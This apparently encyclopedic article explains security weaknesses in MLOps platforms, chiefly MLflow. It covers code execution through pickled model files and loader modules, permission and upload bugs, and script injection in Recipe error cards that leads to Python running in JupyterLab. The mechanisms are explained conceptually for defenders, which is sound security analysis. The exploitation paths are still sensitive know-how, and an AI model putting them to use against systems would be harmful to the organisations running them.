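# Inherent and implementation vulnerabilities in MLOps platforms

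## What MLOps platforms do and how the distinction arose

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of automating the work of training models from data and keeping them running. An MLOps platform is software that trains models, tracks experiments, stores the results and serves predictions. MLflow and Kubeflow are two popular open-source examples. Because these platforms hold an organisation's models and run programs for many people, an attacker who gets into one can often move further into the organisation's systems.

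In 2024, security researchers at JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and scanning software, divided the weaknesses of MLOps platforms into two kinds. An *implementation vulnerability* is a coding mistake that a developer can fix without removing the feature. An *inherent vulnerability* comes from a format or process working as designed, such as a model file that runs code when someone loads it. Updates usually cannot remove an inherent vulnerability without taking away something people use, so the defender has to limit what the code can reach.

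### From training to serving

*Machine learning operations landscape* (Berberi, Kozlov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 open-source tools and describes the work they automate as a loop. A team trains, evaluates, stores, deploys and monitors a model. If the model's accuracy is too low, the team changes it before deploying it. If its performance falls after deployment, the platform retrains it.

For example, a data scientist building a model to predict taxi fares writes the training steps in Python, probably after trying them out in a notebook, a web page that mixes text with blocks of runnable code. The steps form a *pipeline* that fetches the trip records, cleans them, trains and evaluates the model and, if the result is good enough, deploys it. The platform runs the pipeline on its own machines, perhaps every time the records change. Even at this early stage, the platform is executing a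 program that a user wrote, which it must do because a pipeline service exists to run users' programs.

Training produces a model file, which goes into the *model registry*, the shared store from which people and servers fetch versions of the organisation's models. MLflow's Model Registry numbers each version, links it to the training run that produced it, and lets a team attach an alias such as "champion" to the version it wants in production. Any code inside the file runs when a program loads it, not when it is stored, and a registry is meant to let many programs load the same file.

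One of those programs is the server that answers queries. Seldon Core, an open-source serving tool, packs the model into a container (a bundle that keeps a program and its files apart from the rest of the machine) and starts it on a cluster of computers behind a standard web interface. Kubeflow's *Model Registry* connects to a similar tool, KServe, so a team can deploy a registered model directly. The server must load the model before it can predict a fare, and loading it runs any code in the model file on the serving machine.

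| Stage | What a user supplied that may run | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Code blocks, and scripts in their output | The notebook server and the user's browser |
| Pipeline | The Python code of each step | The platform's own machines |
| Data loading | A script stored beside the dataset | Whichever machine loads the data |
| Registry | Nothing, while the model is only in storage | |
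| Reuse and testing | Code inside the model file | A colleague's machine or a test job |
| Serving | Code inside the model file | The serving container |
| Retraining | The pipeline again | The platform's own machines |

The rows of the table differ in who may supply the code. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) points out that everyone expects a pipeline to run code, so editing one ought to require high privileges. In model serving, code runs as a side effect of loading the model, and ordinary users are more likely to have permission to upload a model than to edit a pipeline. An administrator who grants that permission may think it only lets users store a file.

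### How a stored object runs code

*Remote code execution* (RCE) means that an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine. A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with an identifier such as CVE-2024-27132. Administrators use the catalogue to decide what to update. *Deserialization* means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file or message.

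Deserializing a file written with pickle, Python's built-in storage format for objects, can run functions named in the file. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, an object can define a special method, `__reduce__`, that specifies how Python stores it. The method may return a function and its arguments, and Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When another program reads the file, it looks up the function by name, calls it with those arguments, and uses the result as the rebuilt object.

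In a legitimate file, the function might create an empty table and the arguments might be the table's dimensions. But the ordinary reader doesn't check that the function is related to building an object. If the file names Python's `print` function and gives it the word "marker", the reader prints "marker". An attacker would name a function that runs system commands.

*Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article from the security firm Trail of Bits, follows the same process at the level of individual instructions. A pickle file is a small program for a simple machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack. The GLOBAL instruction imports a named function or class, REDUCE applies it to arguments and puts the result on the stack, and a final STOP returns whatever is on top of the stack. A pickle file can do harm even though the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, because REDUCE can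 call any Python function, and that function runs outside the machine with the full power of the language. GLOBAL is risky even alone, because importing a Python module executes the code in it.

The firm also showed how little a victim would notice. Its researchers stored a short list in a pickle file and inserted an instruction to print "Hello World!". When a program loaded the file, the greeting appeared, and then the program received the original list. Checking the list afterwards would not have helped, because it was intact and the inserted code had already run.

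A program can restrict what pickle may call. Python's documentation includes a reader that accepts five harmless built-in types, among them sets and number ranges, and rejects everything else, including the many unusual but legitimate objects in machine-learning models. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain why models contain such objects. Early neural networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full, but a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions has to ship the Python code for it along with the trained numbers, or every user must rewrite that part by hand. The study covered around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing sites. Such code usually travels as separate Python files rather than inside a pickle, but using the model still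 means running its author's code.

### Warnings before 2024

All of this was known before 2024. Python's documentation has carried a warning box about pickle since at least October 2010, and the current wording, that the module "is not secure", dates from August 2019. By November 2019, the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, were telling users that models are programs and that untrusted ones should be run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access.

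The TensorFlow warning is broader than the one about pickle, because a TensorFlow model is a graph of computing operations and need not contain any Python. TensorFlow's developers explain in the later version of their security document that these operations are so powerful that users should assume an untrusted graph can execute arbitrary code. Avoiding pickle therefore isn't enough to make an untrusted model safe. The blog post *On malicious models* (2023) concluded that this is how TensorFlow works "by design" and is not a security vulnerability. JFrog later used the same terms to define a category.

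Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch, another major framework, in January 2021. The maintainers said that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. The firm thought this inadequate, partly because an attacker can insert code into a legitimate model file while the published source code still looks clean. That seems right to me for ordinary users, since checking the published source code would not reveal the inserted code.

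The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) four months before JFrog's talk. Keras is a framework whose models can include a layer made of arbitrary Python code. The center treated this as one case of a general weakness in systems that package data together with code, and named pickle as another. It also distinguished two security policies. The explicit policy, stated in the documentation, is that models are programs. The implicit policy is users' assumption that a trusted library will run only its own code and that a loaded model will only compute predictions. Google considered the documentation sufficient, but the center still issued a CVE. A later section covers disputes of this kind.

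### JFrog's study and the two definitions

JFrog extended this thinking from the model file to the whole platform. Shachar Menashe, who leads the company's security research, presented the work at Black Hat USA, a security conference held in Las Vegas on 7 and 8 August 2024, and the written account followed on 20 August. The team chose six of the most popular open-source platforms, split them into features and looked for an attack on each. *From MLOps to MLOops*, the slides for the talk, maps attacks onto four features: model registries, dataset registries, model serving and pipelines.

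The slides count 20 CVEs in 13 components, and the written account gives "more than 20". By December the total was 22, according to JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), which describes them as flaws in machine-learning projects generally, so the figure is not a count for the six platforms alone. The flaws were found in a deliberate search, so the total shows that they exist and were not hard for one team to find, but not how often they occur. JFrog sells model scanning and advertises it at the end of the account, which is a reason to treat its forecasts with some caution, though this matters less for mechanisms that others can reproduce.

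The team defined inherent vulnerabilities as those "caused by the underlying formats and processes" of the technology. The rest are implementation vulnerabilities, "classic" flaws that are either more common or more serious in MLOps platforms and that should receive a CVE and a patch once someone finds them.

To explain the difference, JFrog imagines a Python library with a function called `unjson_and_unpickle`. The function takes a piece of text in JSON, a plain data format, pulls out one field and passes the contents to pickle's reader. Anyone who controls the text can therefore run code on the machine. Should the library get a CVE? JFrog reports a general consensus that it should not, for three reasons:

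1. Python's own documentation describes the danger of unpickling untrusted data.
2. The function's name discloses that it unpickles, and one would hope the library's documentation repeats the warning.
3. In most cases nobody could "fix" the function without damaging what it does.

The first two reasons concern whether callers are warned of the danger, and the third concerns whether the developer can remove it, so either kind can hold without the other. Suppose the same library called the function `load_settings` and never mentioned pickle. Callers would have no reason to suspect anything, and if the settings were only numbers and text, the developer could store them in JSON and lose nothing. This looks like an ordinary bug, even though the dangerous line of code would be identical. The original example is inherent mostly for the third reason, because unpickling is the function's whole job.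 Even there, JFrog's "in most cases" matters, since a restricted reader might serve some callers well.

JFrog was concerned that machine learning has not had time to develop the common knowledge on which the first two reasons depend. Python programmers have heard about pickle's dangers for years, but someone loading a dataset may not know that it comes with a script, and a scanner won't flag the risk because it has no CVE.

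Their main attack shows why this matters. An attacker uploads a model with hidden code to Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, and a data scientist loads it at work. From that machine the attacker reaches the organisation's model registry through a missing login check, a software flaw or credentials saved there by the data scientist. The attacker then adds code to every stored model, and each colleague or server that fetches the latest version runs it. The route through saved credentials requires no bug in the platform. JFrog therefore promised in its announcement of the talk, *Meet the Frogs at Black Hat USA 2024* (2024), to show an entire organisation infected "even when the platforms are fully patched".

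### The six categories

JFrog lists three inherent categories, of which malicious models are the most important. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the storage options of five major frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and found that every one documents at least one option that allows arbitrary code execution by design. Each also offers a more restricted option, often with a drawback, such as having to supply the model's structure separately. Formats that hold only data, such as Safetensors, avoid the inherent problem, but the software that reads them can still have ordinary bugs. JFrog found such a bug in PyTorch that let a model overwrite files even when loaded under a supposedly safe setting.

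Malicious datasets are rarer, and JFrog found only one library with the problem. By default, Hugging Face's Datasets library downloaded and ran a Python script that had the same name as the dataset. Version 2.20.0, released in mid-2024, required users to enable this explicitly. An update can therefore sometimes address an inherent vulnerability without removing the feature. The remaining inherent category is notebook output, where a script in a displayed result can run Python code.

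The implementation categories are missing authentication, container escape and immature code. The last fits the scheme less well because it is a prediction that there will be many vulnerabilities rather than a type of vulnerability. JFrog supports this prediction by comparing two years of CVEs. MLflow had 15 critical and 23 high-severity entries, while Jenkins, an older tool for automating software builds, had 2 critical and 9 high-severity. JFrog attributes the difference to young projects and to AI experts who are not security experts. That is plausible, but CVE counts also rise with the number of people looking for vulnerabilities, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

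Container escape, in which code breaks out of its container to reach the rest of the system, is hard to classify for another reason. In JFrog's scenarios, the attacker is already running code inside the container, because the platform loads models or executes pipelines there. Escaping may then rely on a flaw in the Linux kernel rather than in the MLOps platform. It may also be unnecessary, as JFrog found with Seldon Core. A malicious model there could tamper with other models without escaping because the platform placed them all in one container, which is closer to an architectural decision than to a coding error.

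Missing authentication is the hardest to classify. JFrog reasonably calls it an implementation vulnerability, since developers can add a login page. But a missing login is much more serious on a pipeline service than on one that displays the weather, because a pipeline service is designed to run programs and would run a stranger's too. JFrog also says that most such cases never get a CVE, although by its own definition an implementation vulnerability should have one.

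JFrog's leading example of the inherent notebook problem also starts with a coding mistake in MLflow, which put text from a file into a web page without sanitizing it. An attacker could use this mistake to insert a script, which could then run Python because of the notebook's design. Most real attacks on these platforms combine inherent and implementation vulnerabilities in this way, so the labels are more useful for describing the separate steps of an attack than a whole attack or product.

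## Loading a model in MLflow

MLflow stores a model as a directory of files. For a scikit-learn model, the directory usually contains the pickled model, lists of the packages it needs, and a short text file named `MLmodel`, which controls how MLflow loads everything else.

Each `MLmodel` file has an entry for one or more *flavors*, MLflow's name for the routines that save and load one type of model. In an example from MLflow's documentation, a scikit-learn model has two flavors. The `sklearn` entry gives the name of the pickled file, `model.pkl`, and the version of scikit-learn. The `python_function` entry, usually shortened to PyFunc, has the single line `loader_module: mlflow.sklearn`, which identifies the Python code that can load the model. PyFunc entries let a prediction server load any Python model in the same way, regardless of which library produced it.

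### From an address to a working model

Suppose a colleague wants to use the taxi-fare model in the registry. They call the function `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` with an address such as `models:/taxi-fares/3`, meaning version 3 of that model. The address can also be a local directory, a location in cloud storage or the identifier of a training run. In version 3.3.2 of MLflow's source code, the function then works through these steps:

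1. MLflow resolves the address and downloads the model's directory, unless it is already on the machine.
2. It compares the model's list of required packages with the installed ones and prints a warning if they differ.
3. It reads the `MLmodel` file and looks for the PyFunc entry. If there isn't one, it stops with an error.
4. It compares the model's Python version with the current one, again only to print a warning.
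5. If the PyFunc entry specifies a code directory, MLflow adds that directory to the list of places where Python looks for modules. A *module* is a file or package of Python code that other programs can import.
6. It imports the module given in `loader_module` and calls that module's `_load_pyfunc` function, passing it the location of the model's data.
7. It wraps the resulting object and checks that the object has a `predict` method.

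Steps 1 to 4 only copy and read files. Supplied code can run in step 6, before the check in step 7, which is meant to catch unusable models rather than hostile ones. The function never checks who wrote the model or whether anyone has changed it since training.

The colleague could instead call `mlflow.sklearn.load_model`, which uses the scikit-learn flavor directly and returns an ordinary scikit-learn object. Both calls open the same `model.pkl`. Deployment tools tend to use the generic function, including MLflow's prediction server and its functions for Apache Spark, a system that spreads work over many machines. Apache's security guidance for Spark warns that a malicious model may run on several machines in a cluster.

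MLflow can also build a separate Python environment with the package versions used in training and load the model there. This prevents version conflicts but doesn't sandbox the model, which runs in an ordinary process on the same machine.

### Where pickle enters

According to Microsoft's documentation on MLflow models, the `MLmodel` format lets each flavor store the model in whatever way works best for its library. Many flavors use pickle or cloudpickle, so they share the same weakness. The *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) from HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, describes it in seven flavors under eight CVEs.

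| Flavor | What the loader opens | CVE | Affected since version |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | The model, with pickle or cloudpickle | CVE-2024-37052, CVE-2024-37053 | 1.1.0 |
| PyFunc (custom Python models) | The custom model object, with cloudpickle | CVE-2024-37054 | 0.9.0 |
| pmdarima (time-series forecasts) | The model, with pickle | CVE-2024-37055 | 1.24.0 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | Models of the scikit-learn type, with cloudpickle | CVE-2024-37056 | 1.23.0 |
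| TensorFlow | An extra file of custom objects, with cloudpickle | CVE-2024-37057 | 2.0.0rc0 |
| LangChain (language-model applications) | An agent's tools, with cloudpickle | CVE-2024-37058 | 2.5.0 |
| PyTorch | The model, with PyTorch's own `torch.load` | CVE-2024-37059 | 0.5.0 |

In each case, the attacker plants a function call in the model's pickled data and uploads the model with MLflow's ordinary `log_model` command. In HiddenLayer's demonstrations, the call only made the machine that loaded the model send four test messages to a public internet address.

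The person who saves a scikit-learn model chooses between pickle and cloudpickle, and the loader uses the same one. An attacker who saves the model can therefore control which one the victim uses, but the choice hardly matters because both can call arbitrary functions.

Cloudpickle is MLflow's default for scikit-learn models and the usual method for custom PyFunc models. Ordinary pickle stores a function by name, so the machine that loads it must already have the function. Cloudpickle can store the function's code, so a data scientist can write a model in a notebook and send it to a server that doesn't have that code. Custom models use cloudpickle because it can carry code, which a restricted reader would block.

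MLflow also saves all of a custom model's attributes when it saves the model. HiddenLayer wrapped a working forecasting model in a custom class and added one attribute that would trigger a command. The wrapper could still forecast normally.

LightGBM and TensorFlow depend less on pickle. LightGBM has its own format for its basic model type, and MLflow uses cloudpickle only for the versions that imitate scikit-learn's interface. The TensorFlow loader opens an extra file of custom objects if one exists. A model with standard layers doesn't need that file, but an attacker who can write to the model's directory could add one. Removing cloudpickle from the TensorFlow flavor would still leave the powerful TensorFlow operations described in the previous section.

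To attack the pmdarima and LangChain flavors, HiddenLayer edited the library code that saves the model. An attacker needs to edit only their own copy of that code. The victim can be running an unmodified copy of MLflow, because they receive only the saved file. MLflow could not solve the problem by refusing to save dangerous objects, because an attacker can write the file with any program, so a defence has to act when somebody loads it.

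For PyTorch models, MLflow instead passes the file to `torch.load`, which unpickles it. To fix this, MLflow's developers would need PyTorch to provide a stricter reader, which they could then choose to use. HiddenLayer classified the PyTorch CVE as code injection and the other seven as deserialization of untrusted data, although the mechanism is the same.

This list of seven flavors is incomplete. MLflow's source code also includes a loader for DSPy, a library for building programs around language models. The loader downloads the model, adds any code directory to Python's search list, and then opens a pickled file. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* says the platform still pickles SHAP explainers, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

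HiddenLayer scored all eight CVEs at 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. That score is for an attack that seriously harms the victim's machine, is easy to carry out over a network, and requires no account but does require the victim to act, in this case by loading the model. An attacker needs no account if anyone can reach and write to the MLflow server. On a server with working access controls, the attacker would first need permission to upload a model, so 8.8 is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

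### Five and a half months of disclosure

HiddenLayer reported the problems on December 20, 2023, following the process in MLflow's security policy. It wrote again on January 15 and January 29, then tried LinkedIn on February 13 and February 22. The maintainers acknowledged the report on February 27, 69 days after HiddenLayer sent it.

HiddenLayer sent two more emails in March. Its deadline for a response and a patch was March 19, 90 days after the report. HiddenLayer tried LinkedIn again two days later. On May 30 it told the maintainers it would publish on June 4, and it did.

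The timeline includes no substantive reply and no patch, and the advisories list the first affected version for each problem but no fixed version. The timeline is HiddenLayer's own record, so it does not establish whether the maintainers overlooked the report or saw nothing they could sensibly fix.

Some later catalogue entries could give the impression that a fix exists. In OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, *PYSEC-2026-1651* (2026) lists 2.14.1 as the last version affected by the PyFunc problem, and *PYSEC-2026-1660* (2026) lists 3.4.0 for PyTorch. Neither entry names a fixed version. The PyFunc range is misleading, because MLflow's source code for 3.3.2 still describes cloudpickle as the way to store custom models, and the default settings in late 2026 still allow pickled models to load. The "last affected" version may only be the newest one anyone had checked,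 but a scanner that used it as the cutoff would treat every later version as safe.

### Running code without pickle

MLflow 2.12.2 introduced Models From Code, a way to save some models as Python scripts. MLflow's documentation recommends it partly because it avoids pickle and its security risks. A script is easier to review than a pickled object, but MLflow has to run it to rebuild the model, so anyone who loads an unreviewed script is still running its author's code.

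A model with no pickled files can also run code through the ordinary PyFunc loading sequence. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (September 8, 2026) describes this as CVE-2026-79721. The weakness is in steps 5 and 6 above. The `MLmodel` file specifies both the code directory and the name of the loader module, so whoever wrote the model controls them.

When a program imports a module, Python searches a list of directories in order and uses the first match. MLflow puts the model's code directory at the front of that list. As with pickle's GLOBAL instruction, importing the module runs the code in it.

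HiddenLayer's demonstration needs only two files. In the `MLmodel` file, `loader_module` is `payload` and the code directory is `.`, which means the model's own directory. The other file, `payload.py`, contains a statement that prints one word and an empty `_load_pyfunc` function. If a user calls `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` on this model, the following happens:

1. MLflow reads the two settings and puts the model's directory at the front of Python's search list.
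2. It asks Python to import `payload`. Python finds `payload.py` in the model's directory and runs it, and the word appears on the screen.
3. MLflow calls `_load_pyfunc`, which returns nothing.
4. MLflow tries to wrap the result, finds no `predict` method and stops with an error.

The printed word shows that the model's code ran before MLflow called the loading function, although the user sees an error and might conclude that the model failed to load. An attacker could also avoid the error by making `_load_pyfunc` return a working model. The example contains no trained parameters and no pickled object, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous pickle instructions would not flag it.

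Loading a model from a registry has the same result, because MLflow downloads the directory and then follows the same steps. The code runs with the permissions of the process that loads the model, so on a data scientist's laptop it could read that person's files and saved passwords, and on a prediction server it could read whatever the server can.

According to HiddenLayer, the weakness has existed since version 0.0.1. An older version of MLflow's source code already includes the current statement that MLflow will import the module specified by the model. The description of the code directory is equally explicit. By JFrog's definition, this is mostly an inherent vulnerability, since the feature works as its developers documented.

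Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) reproduces the CVE record, which lists every version from 0.0.1 onward as affected and gives no fixed version. HiddenLayer scored the vulnerability at 8.6. This score uses a later edition of the scale than the 8.8 of 2024, so the lower number does not mean the vulnerability is less severe. The 8.6 is also based on the attacker having at least a basic account.

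### What MLflow could fix while keeping custom models

MLflow supports custom models because its built-in flavors don't cover every library, and because many models need extra steps before or after a prediction. The taxi-fare model might use a company module that converts street addresses into zones. The model could not run if this module were missing from the prediction server. Databricks, which offers MLflow as a managed service, documents how authors can package such shared modules with a model.

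HiddenLayer points out that MLflow imports the loader module without an allowlist or a trust check. An allowlist could limit MLflow to its own loader modules, such as `mlflow.sklearn`. This would block the demonstration above, because `payload` wouldn't be on the list, but it would also block every custom loader. Models that use MLflow's own loaders would still not be safe, because those loaders open pickled files.

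An attacker could also use the code directory to bypass an allowlist that checks only the loader's name. Suppose a model specifies the approved loader `mlflow.sklearn` but includes its own `sklearn.py` file. Python searches the model's directory first, so it could import that file instead of the real scikit-learn library, unless the program had already imported the real one.

MLflow could reduce that risk by putting the code directory at the end of the list, so that installed libraries take priority. Most custom models would keep working, but some would break, such as a model that depends on its own modified copy of an installed library. The change would not stop the attack in HiddenLayer's example. No installed library is likely to be called `payload`, so Python would continue down the list and find the attacker's file.

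A stricter design would accept only loader code that an administrator had already installed. The company could review its address-conversion module once, install it on the prediction servers and let models refer to it by name. Custom models would still work, but a new model could no longer bring in new modules. However, the PyFunc format is designed to be self-contained, so that anyone with the directory has what they need to load the model. Under the stricter design, the company would have to install each change to its module separately on every machine that uses it. The design would also have to replace pickle, because a model could otherwise still include code in a pickle file.

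MLflow could instead run a trust check before importing anything, verifying that an approved person published the model and that nobody has altered it since. Custom models could then keep their code directories. This would help against a stranger who tampers with a stored model, but not against an approved colleague who is malicious or whose account an attacker has taken over.

The remaining option is to let users refuse models that run supplied code, and MLflow 3.18.0 added a setting for this. When an administrator turns it on, `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` refuses every model, because every PyFunc model specifies the module that loads it. Even the plain scikit-learn example at the start of this section would fail to load through that function. The developers evidently found no simple way to separate dangerous PyFunc models from harmless ones.

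### Bugs that give attackers access to the loader

To exploit any of these loaders, an attacker needs someone else to load their file. An attacker with permission to upload models can upload one, and several ordinary bugs in MLflow gave similar power to people without that permission.

CVE-2025-10279 concerns the temporary directory in which MLflow creates separate Python environments. On Linux, a directory's permissions determine whether its owner, a group of users or everyone on the machine can change its contents. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, reports in *CVE-2025-10279* that MLflow created the directory safely but then changed its permissions so that everyone could write to it.

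Another user of the machine could replace Python files in the environment before MLflow used them. The model itself can be harmless, because the malicious code is in the environment. The attacker has to replace the files at the right moment, so the attack is less reliable than uploading a malicious model. *CVE-2025-10279* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the vulnerability a severity score of 7.0 and lists MLflow 3.4.0 as the fixed version.

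The fix was incomplete. In May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added CVE-2026-4137 for two related functions that still created directories with loose permissions. One made temporary directories that everyone could write to, and the other made directories for downloaded models that everyone in the owner's group could write to.

This second bug can be exploited between steps 1 and 6 of the loading sequence. MLflow downloads the correct taxi-fare model, another user replaces the pickled object in the downloaded copy, and the loader opens the replacement. The copy in the registry stays intact, so an administrator who inspected the registry would find nothing wrong. The danger is greater when many machines share the directory over a network. NVD mentions Databricks, where such sharing is on by default.

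According to a comment in MLflow's source code, the developers loosened the permissions on the download directory, which Python had made private to its owner, so that Spark's worker processes could see it. If the workers only needed to read the model, the group didn't need write permission. The flaw is an implementation vulnerability because the developers could fix it without changing what a model may contain. They fixed it in version 3.11.0.

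CVE-2026-2651 let someone with an ordinary account remotely overwrite another team's model. An MLflow server can pass files between users and the organisation's file storage. For large files, it offers *multipart upload*, in which a user's program sends the file in pieces. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail*, the server did not check whether users had permission for the particular files they were uploading.

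The attacker could replace the files behind a model version that colleagues and servers already use, then wait for the next program to load it, without persuading anyone to try a new model. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.0, slightly above the 8.8 of the pickle CVEs, even though this attacker needs an account. One reason is that the scale gives a higher score when a flaw in one system harms another. Here the flaw is on the MLflow server, but the attacker's code runs on the machine that loads the model.

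Averlon's *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry in a security company's database, gives 3.10.0 as the version with this fix but also lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0, a development version, as affected. Administrators can avoid this uncertainty by installing 3.11.0 or later, which they need anyway for the directory permissions. According to MLflow's current documentation, the built-in login system now also refuses requests to any part of the server for which the developers have not defined a permission rule, so a forgotten rule should no longer leave that part open.

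With these updates, a user without permission can no longer overwrite the taxi-fare model through the upload bug or swap the downloaded copy through the directory bug. The data scientist who maintains the model, or anyone who steals their password, can still publish a new version with any loader module. `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` will import and run that module under the default settings.

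## Recipes, projects and notebooks that run code

MLflow offered two ways to package a training program so that other people could run it. An *MLflow Project* is a directory with a file that gives the command to run. An *MLflow Recipe*, which MLflow 3.0 removed, was a predefined pipeline that users adapted by editing a configuration file. Both are meant to run code, so doing so is not a flaw in itself. The problem arises when they run text that a user thought was only a name or value.

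### What a Recipe contained

A Recipe was a directory. Its main file, `recipe.yaml`, listed the steps in YAML, a plain-text settings format, and a folder held Python files for individual steps. JFrog shows part of an example Recipe that predicts taxi fares in New York. The Recipe sets `target_col`, the column the model learns to predict, to `fare_amount`. The steps form an ordinary training pipeline, and the model qualifies for the registry only if its error is within a threshold of 10.

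Some of the settings were names of Python functions that the Recipe's author wrote in the step files, such as `transformer_fn` for the transform step. A data scientist could run the whole Recipe with two lines of Python. MLflow reported on a step with a *card*, a short HTML report.

Anyone who ran a stranger's Recipe was therefore running that stranger's Python code. A cautious user could read the step files first, but would have had less reason to suspect `recipe.yaml`, and even less to suspect a column name.

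### How a column name became a script

CVE-2024-27132 is a *cross-site scripting* (XSS) flaw in the way MLflow reported errors. XSS lets an attacker's script run inside a web page the victim trusts. Uriya Yavnieli of JFrog's research team discovered the flaw, according to JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2024-000631930* (2024).

JFrog demonstrated it with MLflow's sample Recipe for telling red wine from white. The researchers replaced the column name `is_red` with a short script that opened a pop-up message. Suppose that the script only prints "marker" in the browser's log, and that a data scientist runs the Recipe in JupyterLab, a popular web application for notebooks:

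1. MLflow reads `target_col` and looks for a column of that name in the wine data. There isn't one, because the name is a script.
2. MLflow stops with an error, "Target column '…' not found in ingested dataset", with the script between the inner quotation marks.
3. MLflow creates a card to report the failure and copies the full error text into its HTML without changing any characters.
4. JupyterLab displays the card below the cell. The browser finds script tags in the HTML and runs what is between them, and "marker" appears in the log.

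The attack works only if the Recipe fails, but the attacker can make sure of that by choosing a name no dataset would have.

The standard remedy is *escaping*, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. For instance, `<`, which opens a tag, becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<`. With escaping, the card would show the strange column name as text. MLflow's developers could make this change without removing any functionality from Recipes, so the flaw is an implementation vulnerability.

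### Why a script in JupyterLab can run Python

On an ordinary website, a script of this kind can do whatever the victim could do on the site. MLflow's web interface had such a flaw up to version 3.10.1, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, a public list of known vulnerabilities. An attacker with an account could upload an `MLmodel` file containing a script, which ran when another user viewed the file. The script could take over that user's session or change things on the server in their name, but only within the limits of what the interface allowed.

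JupyterLab has no comparable limit, because its interface is for running programs. Sonar's *More than just data* explains that when a user runs a cell, the page sends the code to a server, which passes it to a *kernel*, the process that executes it. A script in the page can send code the same way. JFrog's demonstration script clicked the button to add a cell, filled the cell with Python and clicked the button to run it. The Python then ran with the data scientist's permissions, as code in a malicious model would.

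JFrog says this works because JupyterLab's page can run Python "as a feature" and because JupyterLab does not sandbox a cell's output from the rest of the page. Only the first reason is unavoidable, since notebooks are meant to run code.

The second, the missing sandbox, is a design choice. A GitHub bug report from October 2022 shows that it can cause problems even without an attacker. A user of Jupyter Notebook, JupyterLab's predecessor, ran two cells. Each displayed a box and had a script to fill it in, the first with "1!" and the second with "2!". Both boxes happened to have the same internal name, so the second script found the first cell's box and wrote "2!" there, leaving its own box empty. The user said the same code worked properly in Google Colab, a rival notebook service. A notebook can therefore keep outputs apart and still run Python, so "inherent" fits the page's power to run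 code better than it fits the missing sandbox.

Jupyter's developers write in their security documentation that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution", but they aim to prevent code from running merely because a user opens someone else's notebook. Jupyter therefore removes dangerous parts from untrusted HTML and never runs untrusted JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages. It trusts any output that the user generates.

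MLflow's failure card falls under that last rule. The data scientist ran the Recipe, so JupyterLab treats the card as the data scientist's own output, although part of its text came from a stranger's YAML file. The trust can also outlast the session, because Jupyter signs a notebook with a secret key that only its user has. When that user reopens the notebook, a matching signature makes the saved output trusted again. A script in the saved output could therefore run each time the data scientist opened the notebook. If a colleague with a different key opened it, Jupyter would treat the same output as untrusted.

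MLflow's developers could fix the missing escaping but not the notebook, which will still run malicious code if another library puts it unescaped into its output. In The Hacker News' *MLOps Platforms* (2024), JFrog's researchers recommend treating every XSS flaw in a machine-learning library as potential code execution, because data scientists may be using the library in a notebook.

### The same mistake with a dataset

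JFrog found a second flaw in Recipes, CVE-2024-27133. MLflow also failed to escape the fields of dataset tables, so an attacker could put the script in the data instead of the configuration file. JFrog's *JFSA-2024-000631932* (2024) reports that, as with the first flaw, running the Recipe in a notebook runs the attacker's code on the user's machine.

CVE-2024-27133 is arguably the more important flaw, because the victim can be a data scientist running their own Recipe. The attack works if they run it on taxi records from an outside source and one record has a script in place of a street name. To exploit CVE-2024-27132, an attacker has to get the victim to run an altered Recipe, and someone who can alter a whole Recipe could put hostile Python in the step files instead. Putting a script in the column name in the YAML file is useful mainly when the victim checks the Python but not the settings,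 or when the attacker can edit only the settings.

Both flaws affect MLflow up to and including 2.9.2 and are fixed in 2.10.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-27132* (2024) and *CVE-2024-27133* (2024). Severity scores differ between databases. JFrog, which issued both CVEs, scored each at 7.5 out of 10, or "high". For CVE-2024-27132, NVD's score is 9.6, or "critical", and the record at GCVE (2024), another public catalogue, lists both scores. For CVE-2024-27133, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-241* (2024) also lists 9.6, while MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-27133* (2024), lists JFrog's 7.5.

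The scores differ only because of two judgements. JFrog rated the attack as complex and assumed that the harm stays within the vulnerable system, while NVD rated it as simple and assumed that the harm spreads to another system. NVD seems right about complexity, because once the victim runs the Recipe in a notebook, the attack doesn't depend on luck or timing. JFrog seems right about the spread, because the attacker's Python code runs as the same user that MLflow was already running as. Combining those two judgements gives a score of 8.8, the same score that HiddenLayer gave to MLflow's pickle-loading flaws.

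None of these numbers measures how often attackers use the flaw. GCVE's record also includes a November 2026 forecast of about a 0.9% chance that attackers will exploit it in the near future.

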